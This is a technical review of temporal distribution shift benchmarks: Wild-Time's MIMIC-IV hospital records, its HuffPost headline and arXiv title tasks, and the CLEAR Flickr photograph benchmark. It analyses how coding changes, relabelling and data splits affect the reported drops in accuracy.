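Researchers still use the WILDS version to test general methods for distribution shift. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) fine-tuned four versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and their captions, and reported that its method consistently improved robustness. But the paper describes a test set of 17 held-out countries and a training set of over 340,000 images. Neither matches the WILDS split, so the paper's scores are not a reliable measure of progress on the original test.

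*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) treats the 11 training years as separate domains and reports overall, average and worst-region accuracy. It also measures the drop from ID validation accuracy to OOD test accuracy. These two sets contain different places, so the choice of places can affect the drop. For Koh and colleagues' original model, this calculation would give a drop of 8.2 points (61.2 − 53.0). The drop is 6.7 points when both scores come from the test places, so the other 1.5 points have nothing to do with the passage of time.

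## MIMIC-IV: hospital records from 2008 to 2019

The hospital records in *Wild-Time* describe patients with diagnosis and treatment codes, and American hospitals switched to a new coding system in the middle of the test years. A model trained on the old codes can lose accuracy even if patients and treatments stay the same.

Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2021) compiled the source database, *MIMIC-IV*, from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit (ICU) between 2008 and 2019.

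### Why the dates are three-year blocks

US privacy law treats exact admission dates as potentially identifying, so Johnson and colleagues moved each patient's dates into the future by a random number of days. All of one patient's dates move by the same amount, which keeps the intervals between them correct, but two patients who both seem to arrive in 2130 may have arrived years apart.

The database also gives one shifted year for each patient, called the anchor year, and the three-year block containing the true year. If the anchor year is 2158 and the block is 2011–2013, a stay dated 2158 took place in one of those three years. A stay dated 2160 took place between 2013 and 2015, a range that spans two blocks. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) estimates individual years by counting from the middle of the block. Yao and colleagues use the four blocks as their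 time periods but do not explain how they assigned stays outside the anchor year.

### Two tasks from lists of codes

Each of the 270,617 records is one hospital stay. (The main text of *Wild-Time* gives 216,487, the 80% set aside for training.) The input is a list of codes for the patient's diagnoses and treatments. Yao and colleagues describe these as codes from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9). In one sample record, 560 stands for a blocked intestine, 278 for obesity and 311 for depression. One transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses the list to predict whether the patient returned to hospital within 15 days. Another predicts whether the patient died during the stay.

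A doctor could not use the second task as a forecast. According to MIMIC's documentation page *The d_icd_diagnoses table*, the hospital assigns diagnosis codes for billing at the end of a stay. By then the patient has died or gone home.

Yao and colleagues measure performance on the mortality task by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. Accuracy would be misleading here because deaths are rare. If 7% of patients die, a model that always predicts survival is right 93% of the time, but its AUC is only 50%.

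Ordinary training (ERM) on 2008–2013 gave these results, with standard deviations over three random seeds:

| Task | Measure | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Accuracy (%) | 73.00 ± 2.94 | 61.33 ± 3.45 | 11.67 |
| Death in hospital | AUC (%) | 90.89 ± 0.59 | 72.89 ± 8.96 | 18.00 |

The spread of 8.96 points implies a standard error of about 5.2 points for the later mortality score. The fall is about three and a half times the standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. CORAL, the best alternative method on this task, beat ordinary training by 5.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

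The readmission result has a different weakness, which is that later readmissions may simply be harder to predict from codes. Yao and colleagues trained another model on records from all four blocks and tested it on the later ones. It scored 91.00 on mortality, so the later deaths were not inherently harder to rank. On readmission it scored only 57.18%, lower than the model trained on early records alone. Yao and colleagues conclude that difficulty doesn't explain the falls on any task, but the readmission score doesn't support that.

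### The change of codes in October 2015

American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015. ICD-10 codes are more detailed and have a different format. Lupus, for example, is 710.0 in ICD-9 and M32.9 in ICD-10. MIMIC-IV stores both kinds of code, with a column giving the version. *Mimic-IV-ICD* (2023), a benchmark for assigning codes to clinical text, reports 209,359 discharge documents with ICD-9 codes and 122,317 with ICD-10 codes.

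It is unclear how *Wild-Time* handles the later codes. Its description of the data mentions only ICD-9, yet it counts 57,490 stays in 2017–2019, when the hospital was using ICD-10. If Yao and colleagues had discarded ICD-10 codes, that block should be almost empty. They describe no conversion between versions, and the setup instructions list only four tables to download (patients, admissions, diagnoses and procedures), none of which maps one version to the other. Most likely, the model is trained on ICD-9 codes and then tested on ICD-10 codes that were not in its training data. That could also help explain the large spread between seeds, since a network's response to an unfamiliar code depends partly on its random starting weights.

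The scores in the two test blocks are consistent with this. An average AUC of 72.89 and a worst-block score of 65.80 imply about 80 in the other block, and Yao and colleagues report that performance declined over time. The hospital still used ICD-9 for 21 of the 36 months in 2014–2016, while 2017–2019 is all after the change. Gradual changes in medicine could also produce this pattern. Yao and colleagues meant to include only gradual shifts, but three-year blocks can make a sudden shift look gradual.

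More direct evidence comes from Yang, Karstens and colleagues, who removed the codes from a different prediction task in *AI Gone Astray* (2022). They used MIMIC-IV to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, six hours before its onset. One set of inputs imitated those of a commercial system sold by Epic, a maker of hospital software, and included nine conditions identified by ICD codes, such as diabetes. They trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which reads the measurements hour by hour, on 2008–2010. The table gives AUC as a fraction, as most clinical papers do:

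| Model and inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, with ICD codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Recurrent network, without | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, with ICD codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, without | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

Without the codes, the network's decline shrank from 0.204 to 0.045. Yang and colleagues conclude that the coding change was a major cause of the decline. This is convincing for the network, but logistic regression fell by about 0.08 with or without the codes, so the effect depends on how heavily a model relies on them. The transformer in *Wild-Time* uses only codes as input.

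The 18-point fall in *Wild-Time* therefore combines changes in patients and treatment with a change in how records were coded, in unknown proportions. The version column can help separate them, because it shows which stays in 2014–2016 came before the coding change. If AUC on those stays remained near 91, the coding change would probably be the main cause of the fall.

Researchers can also remove much of the problem beforehand. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) converts MIMIC-IV's ICD-9 codes to ICD-10 before training. An earlier software change at the same hospital gave white blood cell counts a new item number in 2008. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor et al., 2019) merges the old and new item numbers into one measurement. Such conversions are imperfect when the new system makes finer distinctions than the old one.

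### A clinical test of methods for distribution shift

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) used the same database for a test closer to clinical practice. They chose one ICU stay per adult patient, which gave about 9,000 to 10,300 patients per block, and made every prediction four hours after ICU admission. The inputs included laboratory results, prescriptions, bedside measurements and demographics. They used diagnosis and procedure codes only from before the ICU admission, because codes for the current stay would not yet exist.

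| Task | Outcome to predict | Patients affected, 2008–2010 (%) | Patients affected, 2017–2019 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Death in hospital within 7 days | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Long stay | More than 3 further days in the ICU | 29.8 | 35.2 |
| Invasive ventilation | Start within 24 hours | 10.2 | 11.4 |
| Sepsis | Onset within 7 days | 12.7 | 10.6 |

They first trained networks with ERM on 2008–2010, tested them on each later block, and compared them with an oracle model trained on that block. Sepsis prediction in 2017–2019 had the largest loss, with AUC dropping by 0.090 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101). Prediction of long stays also got noticeably worse, while mortality and ventilation prediction changed less. Mortality prediction lost less than half of what it lost in *Wild-Time*, which used data from the same hospital. The tasks differ in several ways, but the comparison adds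 to the suspicion that *Wild-Time*'s inputs caused much of its drop.

Guo and colleagues then trained on 2008–2016 and tested on 2017–2019, comparing ERM with two groups of methods. The domain generalization methods used only data from 2008–2016 and treated each block of years as a domain. They included IRM, GroupDRO and three methods that make the model's internal representations or predictions more alike across blocks: CORAL, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and adversarial learning. Unsupervised domain adaptation used the last three methods to align patients from 2008–2016 with 100 to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019, without using the later patients' outcomes. Guo and colleagues trained 20 networks for each combination of task, method and setting.

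Neither group was reliably better than ERM trained on the same years. A few models scored significantly higher and others significantly lower, with differences in AUC between −0.003 and 0.050. The paper's abstract doesn't specify which score was subtracted from which, but its conclusion makes most sense if 0.050 is a loss. Tuning tended to choose settings at which the special methods barely affected training, and stronger settings didn't help. More recent data did help, as ERM trained on 2008–2016 beat ERM trained on 2008–2010 by up to 0.049, though it was still up to 0.071 behind the oracle model.

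To show what this means on a ward, Guo and colleagues estimated the results for 100 ICU patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if the model raises an alarm whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10%:

| Training data and method | Test years | Missed cases among 11 | False alarms among 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, ERM | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010, ERM | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016, ERM | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
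| 2008–2016 and 1,500 unlabelled later patients, adversarial learning | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019, ERM (oracle) | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The ageing model misses one more case and raises seven more false alarms than a hospital would expect from its original test. Retraining on more recent years lets the model catch the missed case and one more, while adversarial learning adds almost nothing.

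Guo and colleagues didn't investigate why sepsis prediction worsened most, but Yang and colleagues found a possible reason. Under the standard definition, the time of onset depends partly on when staff order antibiotics and take samples for laboratory culture. In 2017–2019 staff took fewer samples early in ICU stays, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission. The label changed with hospital practice, and aligning the inputs across years can't correct that.

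Adaptation helped slightly more in a later test. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) trained models on patients from 2012 to 2021 in OCHIN, a dataset from a network of community clinics, and tested them on later patients. Methods that align internal features improved on the unadapted model, but DANN, a form of adversarial learning, made very little difference.

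### Models pretrained on health records

*EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) tested pretraining after invariant learning had failed to help. The data came from Stanford's hospitals and included exact years. The researchers trained a network to predict the next day's medical codes in a patient's record from those of earlier days. They then froze the network and trained a logistic regression on its summary of each patient. The baseline was a logistic regression on simple indicators of which diagnoses, drugs and tests appeared in the record. In the main comparison, both pretraining and task training used no data from after 2012.

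The baseline's AUC declined over time mainly on two of the four tasks, and pretraining reduced both declines. For hospital stays of a week or more, AUC fell by an average of 1.3% with pretraining and 4.5% without. For transfer to intensive care, it had fallen by 3.3% with pretraining and 8.0% without by 2017–2021. But for readmission within 30 days, the pretrained model's AUC fell by 7.3%, compared with 4.4% for the baseline. Results were also mixed for calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual rates.

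Pretraining on more patients, up to 1.8 million, improved the transformer version further. The larger collections also included more recent years, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size. The study also doesn't show whether pretraining would still help after an untranslated coding change like the one in *Wild-Time*, because Stanford's records used a common data format and the network also received the broader categories above each code.

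Newer studies of pretrained models often test on later data without measuring how much performance drops. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2026) reports its main results on records from 2024, which are more recent than the pretraining data.

Even without pretraining, a model can perform almost as well when its training data is many years old. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) trained a separate model on each year of data from 2008 to 2017 in Hong Kong's public hospitals and tested them all on data from 2018. AUC for mortality was 0.026 lower for the model trained on 2008 data (0.852) than for the one trained on 2017 data (0.878).

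A model's AUC can also stay stable while its predictions become less useful in practice. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 had an average AUC of 0.875 over the next six years, slightly above its training AUC of 0.860. But its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can stay the same even if every predicted risk is too high, but a hospital needs an accurate total to plan its beds.

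## HuffPost headlines and arXiv paper titles

The two text tasks in *Wild-Time* both consist of sorting short texts into categories. In one, a model receives a headline from the American news site HuffPost and predicts its section from 11 possibilities, such as Business, Comedy or Science. In the other, it receives the title of a paper on arXiv and predicts the paper's primary subject category from 172. Yao and colleagues used the same kind of network for both. It was DistilBERT, a compact language model pretrained on general text, with an extra layer that chooses the category. Ordinary training (ERM) gave these results, with standard deviations over three random seeds:

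| Task | Training years | Test years | Accuracy, training years (%) | Accuracy, later years (%) | Fall (points) | Worst later year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.40 ± 0.05 | 70.42 ± 1.15 | 8.98 | 68.71 |
| arXiv | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.78 ± 0.16 | 45.94 ± 0.97 | 7.84 | 44.09 |

Both drops are more than ten times their standard error, so the choice of seeds does not explain them. The models still did far better on later text than random guessing, which would score about 9% on headlines and under 1% on titles.

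### A news site that changed its sections

*News Category Dataset* (Misra, 2022) contains 210,294 headlines from HuffPost's online archive, each with its date and section. About 200,000 date from before the end of May 2018, when the site stopped keeping a full archive. The last test year in *Wild-Time* therefore covers only about five months.

Misra's dataset has 42 sections. Yao and colleagues kept only the 11 that appear in every year from 2012 to 2018, which left 63,907 headlines, about a third of the total. They dropped Politics, by far the largest section with 35,602 headlines, so it must be missing from at least one year. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026) counts the headlines in four large sections by year, and one of them, apparently Politics, has none in 2012 or 2013.

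HuffPost surely covered the 2012 presidential election, so either the archive lacks those articles or the site put them in other sections. Wild-Time's training examples include a 2012 headline labeled Tech, "Killer Fail: How Romney's Broken Orca App Cost Him Thousand of Votes", which supports the second explanation. A few years later, HuffPost might have put a similar story in Politics, which would have excluded it from the benchmark.

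The same yearly counts suggest that the mix of sections changed a lot. Travel has roughly 4,000 headlines in each of 2012 and 2013, about half of Wild-Time's headlines for those years. Misra's whole dataset has only 9,900 Travel headlines, so Travel can make up at most about 4% of the benchmark from 2014 onwards. These figures are approximate because the paper resampled the data before counting.

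Accuracy also fell quickly. The three test years average 70.42% and none is below 68.71%, so accuracy in 2016 was at most about 73.8%. That is at least 5.6 points lower than in the training years, only one year after they ended. English doesn't change that fast, so a new set of sections, a different mix of stories or an election year would be a better explanation.

### Two million paper titles

Clement, Bierbaum and colleagues (2019) proposed arXiv as a source of data for machine learning. arXiv then held 1.5 million papers from 28 years, with titles, authors and subject categories. For *Wild-Time*, Yao and colleagues took 2,057,952 titles from a later public release of this metadata.

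Wild-Time dates each arXiv paper by the last update to its record rather than its submission date, so a 2005 paper revised in 2018 counts as a 2018 paper. Its yearly counts for 2007 to 2018 add up to 1.39 million, almost as many papers as arXiv had ever received, so they must include most of the papers from before 2007. There are 229,161 titles for 2009 but only 56,295 for 2010, probably because of a bulk update to old records.

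Dating papers by their last update puts older papers into the test years. A model trained on older titles should do relatively well on these, so the 7.84-point drop probably understates the loss on papers first posted in those years. The dating doesn't leak future papers into the training set, since any paper last updated by 2016 already existed by then.

Yao and colleagues trained the model for 6,000 steps with 64 titles per step, or 384,000 titles in all, so it never processed most of the more than one million titles in the training set. Consistent with this, cutting the training set to a third of its size left accuracy almost unchanged, at 53.55% for the training years and 46.07% for the later ones. The same experiment on headlines gave about 12% for the later years, which is close to guessing and looks like a mistake. Longer training might well raise both scores for titles, but its effect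 on the gap between them is unknown. BERT, the larger network from which DistilBERT derives, did only a little better, scoring 47.51% on the later titles.

As a control, the researchers trained models on all years. These scored 78.11% on the later headlines and 52.12% on the later titles, which recovers most of both losses. Overlap between the training and test sets probably inflated the headline figure, as it did for the school portraits. The figure for titles is more reliable. If that model also trained for 6,000 steps, it processed only about a fifth of the titles, each of them once.

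### New words, a different mix and different labels

Events bring new names into headlines. In November 2012, a mention of the Orca app strongly suggested that a headline belonged to the Tech section, but it was of little use afterwards. Wild-Time's example of a later Tech headline is about a Tesla crash that may have involved Autopilot, which hardly featured in the early training years. This is covariate shift, and its speed depends on the source of the text. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) compared the 10,000 most frequent words from different periods in several collections. Neighbouring periods shared more words than distant ones, but the vocabulary of Yelp's restaurant reviews hardly changed.

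Thomas and colleagues measured how web text as a whole has changed since 2013. They used a language model to turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged these lists for each year. The averages moved further from the 2013 average almost every year, and the change within one collection could be as large as the difference between two collections. AI-written text is a newer source of drift. Its estimated share was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply, along with the frequency of "delve". The *Wild-Time* titles stop in 2022 and contain almost none of this change.

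Label shift, a change in the mix of categories, is also common in text that spans several years. Misra found that HuffPost published a lot about wellness, parenting and beauty in 2013, but had shifted towards politics, world news and entertainment by 2017. In a collection of tweets by American politicians, Luu and colleagues found more than two Republican tweets for every Democratic one in 2015, and the reverse by 2020.

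An invented example shows how such a change lowers accuracy by itself. Suppose a site has only two sections, Travel and Business. Every year, 60% of the headlines in each section are easy to place, and the other 40% are about airlines and could belong to either. Travel supplies 75% of all headlines in the training years and 25% in later years.

| Per 100 headlines (invented) | Training years | Later years |
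|---|---|---|
| Easy, Travel | 45 | 15 |
| Easy, Business | 15 | 45 |
| Airlines, Travel | 30 | 10 |
| Airlines, Business | 10 | 30 |
| Correct, if the model labels all airline headlines Travel | 90 | 70 |

In the training years, the model does best by labelling every airline headline Travel, which gives an accuracy of 45 + 15 + 30 = 90%. In the later years, the same rule gives 15 + 45 + 10 = 70%. The model still labels 100% of Travel headlines and 60% of Business headlines correctly, but most headlines are now from Business. A model trained on the later years would label airline headlines Business and score 90% again. Anyone who knew the new proportions could make the same change without collecting new headlines.

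Changes in labelling habits are the hardest kind of drift to measure. Misra's list includes separate sections called Arts, Arts & Culture, and Culture & Arts, and nobody could tell from a headline which name the site would use. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping sections that were missing from some years. They describe no such filter for arXiv's categories, so if arXiv opened a category after 2016, the model had no training titles for it and got all of its papers wrong.

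The label for a topic can also move between established categories, as with research on neural network attacks. Wild-Time includes two example papers about inputs designed to fool a model. "The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings", from the training years, has cryptography and security as its primary category. The later paper, "Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation", is in machine learning.

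The move may have happened because machine learning researchers started to write more papers about attacks, or because authors started to choose a different category for the same kind of paper. Distinguishing the two would require labeling old and new titles by one fixed standard. How much such a move lowers accuracy also depends on the scoring. *Wild-Time* counts only the primary category as correct, although many papers belong to two fields. Holzinger and Colletti let each arXiv paper have several correct categories, so a change in which category comes first should matter less.

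### Which text classifiers age

Luu and colleagues measured how the time between training and test data affected the performance of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on eight text tasks. For each task, they fixed the test period and varied the training period, using the same amount of training data each time. They estimated how many F1 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) a model lost for each year between training and test. The loss was 7.72 points a year for identifying a politician's party from a tweet and 5.46 for identifying which of three news organizations published an article. It was only 0.96 for classifying a name in a tweet as a person, place or organization, and 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review.

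The party task shows why the fixed test period matters. A model trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, a fall of 43.0 points. A model trained on tweets from 2020 scored only 78.0 on that year, so 13.4 points of the fall came from the later tweets being harder. The other 29.6 came from the age of the training data.

Extra pretraining on unlabelled tweets from 2020, before training on the 2015 labels, raised GPT-2's score on 2020 only from 48.4 to 50.8. The main cause must therefore have been a change in the link between the text and the label, including the reversed proportions of the two parties, rather than unfamiliar words.

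In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) separated two effects that earlier studies had often mixed, the change in one model's score over time and the gain from training a newer model. They divided 18 years of data into three-year periods and trained a separate model on each. The table gives F1 for two of their tasks, predicting the section of a *New York Times* article (1987–2004) and detecting negative Amazon reviews (2001–2018). RoBERTa is a pretrained language model, and the other network started with random word representations.

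| Task and model | Oldest model, next period | Oldest model, last period | Newest model, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| News section, RoBERTa | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |
| News section, no pretraining | 59.7 | 48.0 | 68.6 |
| Negative reviews, RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Negative reviews, no pretraining | 41.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 |

RoBERTa's score on reviews rose by 4.0 points over twelve years without any update, but it was still 5.0 points below that of a model trained on more recent reviews. The comparison with the newer model is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to pay for new labels. On news sections, RoBERTa's score fell over time and was also below that of a model trained on more recent news. Pretraining reduced the decline on news and was associated with a gain on reviews, though RoBERTa's pretraining data may have included text from the test years.

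Two other studies also found that models trained on older reviews do only slightly worse on newer ones. Koh and colleagues trained a model on Yelp reviews from 2006 to 2013 and tested it on each year from 2014 to 2019, a split they left out of *WILDS*. Its largest loss relative to a model trained on the later years was 3.1 points, in 2018. Luu and colleagues used a different model and found a loss of about one point over five years on Yelp reviews.

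According to the summary in *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), Lukes and Søgaard showed in 2018 that some words in reviews change between positive and negative over time, which harms sentiment classifiers trained on older data. The type of model may explain why later results were more reassuring. Agarwal and Nenkova point out that most early research used models that only count words, and their own network without pretraining also got worse on reviews. A pretrained model can use the rest of the sentence when one word has changed its tone.

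Reviews probably also have more stable labels than news. A reviewer can praise a new restaurant in the same terms as an old one, and five stars still means approval. A news story's label is its section, which depends on the story's subject, and the subjects change every week.

RoBERTa lost 6.0 points on the *New York Times* data over twelve years, while DistilBERT lost 9.0 on HuffPost within three. The comparison is rough, since the models and measures differ and Yao and colleagues chose the cut with the largest gap. But Agarwal and Nenkova had merged *New York Times* sections with overlapping names, which removes some of the drift in labels. HuffPost's larger loss is what one would expect if its changing sections caused a good part of the fall.

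### Findings since 2025

The experiments with GPT-2 and RoBERTa are now five years old, but newer methods have not eliminated the drop in performance on later text. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) returned to both *Wild-Time* text tasks and found no method that consistently did better than using the most recently trained model. They also tested a news summarization model trained in January 2012. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 30% higher on later months than that of a regularly updated model.

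Some classes can also lose much more accuracy than the average suggests. *Latent States in Neural Networks* cites a 2023 study by Stepanova and Ross in which models did worse on later data than on a random split, and the rarest classes lost the most. Paper titles fall into 172 categories of very unequal size, so a small field could lose far more than 7.84 points with almost no effect on the overall accuracy.

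## CLEAR: ten changing visual concepts in Flickr photographs, 2004 to 2014

In 2021, Lin and colleagues presented CLEAR, a collection of dated Flickr photographs for continual learning research. The field's usual tests changed the data in artificial jumps, and the team wanted a test in which the data were ordinary photographs and changed gradually.

### The case against artificial jumps

Permuted MNIST turns one set of handwritten digits into a series of tasks by rearranging the pixels at random for each task. Split-CIFAR divides the classes of a standard image dataset into groups and gives the model one group at a time. For CORe50, people changed the lighting and background of the objects by hand.

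Lin and colleagues object that real data seldom change this abruptly, and that the jumps may make the problem needlessly hard. Learning one arrangement of pixels doesn't help a model with the next, so the test can measure forgetting but not whether old knowledge helps with new data. Crude methods can also do well. GDumb, for instance, stores a sample of past examples and trains a new network on them for each task, which loses little if learning earlier tasks doesn't help with later ones.

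On CLEAR, GDumb scored 66.0%, while the best method with the same kind of network scored 77.8%. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that CLEAR changes smoothly. But GDumb learns from only one period's worth of images at a time, while most of the other methods build on what they learned from every period, so it would also do badly if the photographs didn't change at all. Its low score is better evidence that the periods are alike than that they change gradually.

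### From 7.8 million photographs to 33,000 labelled ones

The photographs come from YFCC100M, a public collection of about 100 million images and videos that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Lin and colleagues downloaded a random 7.8 million images, sorted them by upload date and divided them into 11 consecutive periods of about 700,000 images each. They kept the first, period 0, for pretraining without labels and collected labelled images for periods 1 to 10.

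CLEAR covers ten concepts whose appearance changes with fashion, new products or events: computer, camera, bus, sweater, dress, racing, hockey, cosplay, baseball and soccer. Cosplay, in which people dress up as fictional characters, changes especially fast because new characters keep becoming popular.

The researchers found pictures of each concept with CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP converts a picture or a phrase into a list of 1,024 numbers. The cosine similarity between the two lists is higher when the picture fits the phrase better. For each concept and period, the researchers kept the top 0.1%, or about 700 pictures, and removed any that ranked high for several concepts. More specific phrases, such as "laptop" for computers, often worked better.

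CLIP was wrong about 20% of the time, so at least three crowd workers checked each image. They also flagged inappropriate images, some of them pornographic. For each period, the final collection has 300 images per concept and 300 background images that match none of the concepts, which makes 3,300 labelled images per period and 33,000 in all. According to Lin and colleagues, using CLIP first cut the cost of labelling by 99%.

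The periods contain equal numbers of photographs but may differ in length. Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, date the labelled images to 2007–2014, so the ten labelled periods average less than ten months each. A photograph can also be uploaded long after it was taken. For example, a 1998 holiday picture scanned and uploaded in 2010 would add a 1998 computer or dress to the 2010 data. YFCC100M records when many photographs were taken, so researchers could check how common this is.

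### The streaming protocol

Under the conventional protocol, Lin and colleagues split each period's images at random into 2,310 for training and 990 for testing. Under their streaming protocol, they train a model on all 3,300 images from one period and test it on all 3,300 from the next, which then become training data. They use period 10 only for testing.

This gives more images for both training and testing. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of test images is about 0.95 percentage points with 990 images and 0.52 with 3,300.

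The drawback is that researchers can't measure forgetting and have no ID accuracy to compare with the next-period score. Lin and colleagues argue that performance on outdated data may matter less than a good estimate of performance on future data. That is reasonable for a system that only handles new pictures, but less so for one that must also search a photo archive.

They therefore reported results under both protocols. They later released separate test images for every labelled period, and CLEAR Benchmark's *Evaluation Protocol on CLEAR* calls for testing each model on all ten periods, which restores the full matrix.

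### Accuracy on the same period and the next

The table gives some of Lin and colleagues' results. Learning without forgetting (LwF) trains the updated model to keep some of the old model's predictions, and experience replay mixes stored images from earlier periods with new ones.

| Network and method | Same-period mean, conventional (%) | Next-period mean, conventional (%) | Next-period mean, streaming (%) |
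|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining, LwF | 77.8 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| No pretraining, experience replay | 77.3 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| No pretraining, GDumb | 66.0 | 64.3 | 67.4 |
| Pretrained features, A-GEM | 91.9 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Pretrained features, experience replay | 91.7 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Pretrained features, GDumb | 85.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |

For every method Lin and colleagues tried, the next-period mean was lower than the same-period mean, by 1.7 to 2.8 points without pretraining and by 0.5 to 1.2 points with pretrained features. They conclude that testing on the same period overstates performance.

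Some of this small gap may have causes other than changes in the world. People often upload several photographs of one event together, and a random split can put some in the training set and others in the test set, which makes the test on the model's own period easier than the test on the next. The same-period mean also includes the model trained up to period 10, which has learned from the most data. The next-period mean excludes that model because there is no later period to test it on.

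The streaming scores are higher than the conventional next-period scores, and for LwF they are also higher than the same-period mean. Lin and colleagues write that streaming can partially address the drop. However, streaming supplies about 43% more training images, which would probably raise same-period accuracy as well, and it doesn't reduce the drift in the photographs.

Accuracy falls more over longer intervals. For example, the model trained on period 1 with pretrained features fell from 90% to 82%.

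### Features learned without labels

Pretrained features mattered far more than the choice of continual learning method. Lin and colleagues produced them by training a network on the 700,000 photographs of period 0 with MoCo V2, a self-supervised method similar to SimCLR. They then froze the network and trained only a linear layer, which computes a separate weighted sum of the features for each class. The best same-period mean rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

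The pretrained network was a ResNet-50, which is larger than the ResNet-18 that the researchers trained without pretraining. Its pretraining also used about 300 times as many pictures as one period's training set contains. The 14-point improvement reflects both the larger network and the additional pictures. None of it comes from newer content, because all the pretraining photographs are older than the labelled ones. Features learned from the oldest pictures were good enough for about 90% accuracy on the later ones, which suggests that most of the visual differences between classes such as bus and dress stayed the same.

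### Why a small memory should favour recent images

Several continual learning methods store a limited number of past images. Reservoir sampling is a simple way to choose them. It fills a memory with the first k images, then stores the i-th image with probability k/i in place of a random old one, so every image so far has the same chance of being in the memory. Lin and colleagues multiplied this probability by a factor α, where a value above 1 makes the memory hold a larger share of recent images. In the most extreme version, they stored every new image. Because the memory was the size of one period, it held only images from the latest period.

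With pretrained features, this version raised the next-period mean under the conventional protocol from 88.8% to 90.5%. Favouring recent images helped more without pretraining, raising the mean from 67.7% to 72.7%.

One reason is that the next period resembles the latest one more than it resembles the first. There is also a simpler reason, which has nothing to do with drift. With uniform sampling, new images make up about half the memory after two periods, a third after three and a tenth after ten. The model trains only on what is in memory, so over ten periods it learns from roughly

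1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9 periods' worth of different images.

If the memory always holds the images from the latest period, the model eventually learns from all ten periods. Each update starts from the previous model, so the model retains some of what it learned from images no longer in memory.

Much of the benefit of recent images probably comes from training on more images, because accuracy on earlier periods also rose, from 90.6% to 91.7% with pretrained features and from 70.0% to 75.8% without them. If recent images helped only by resembling the next test, accuracy on earlier periods should have stayed the same or fallen.

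A picture's date is also only a rough guide to how useful it will be for training. Jain and Shenoy (2022), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, trained a second network to weight training pictures so that a classifier would do well on slightly later data. On CLEAR-100, a larger version of the benchmark, the network gave the most weight to modern-looking objects. The evidence for this is a set of example pictures, but it fits a collection where some new uploads show old things.

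### CLEAR-100 and the 2022 challenge

CLEAR-100 has 100 classes, including watches, video games, firefighters and power plants. It draws on about 40 million photographs and has roughly 10,000 training images and 5,000 test images per period. Lin and colleagues hoped the two versions would become standard tests for continual learning, as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are for ordinary image classification.

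CLEAR Benchmark's *CVPR 2022 VPLOW Workshop Challenge Track* (2022), the organizers' slides for a competition, includes results for a ResNet-18 trained on the first period of CLEAR-100. It scored 42.0% on that period, 39.4% on the second and 36.6% on the tenth. A model trained on all ten periods scored 67.2% on the tenth. The organizers present this gain as the benefit of continual learning, but the second model had ten times as many training images. The first model scored only 5.4 points lower on the tenth period than on the first, so most of the 30.6-point difference between the models probably comes from the amount of data.

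Almost half of the 5.4-point drop came between the first period and the second, and the other eight steps together accounted for 2.8 points. Steady drift would spread the drop more evenly. A large first drop would occur if related photographs were on both sides of the train-test split within a period, because they would make the test easier only when the model was tested on the period it was trained on.

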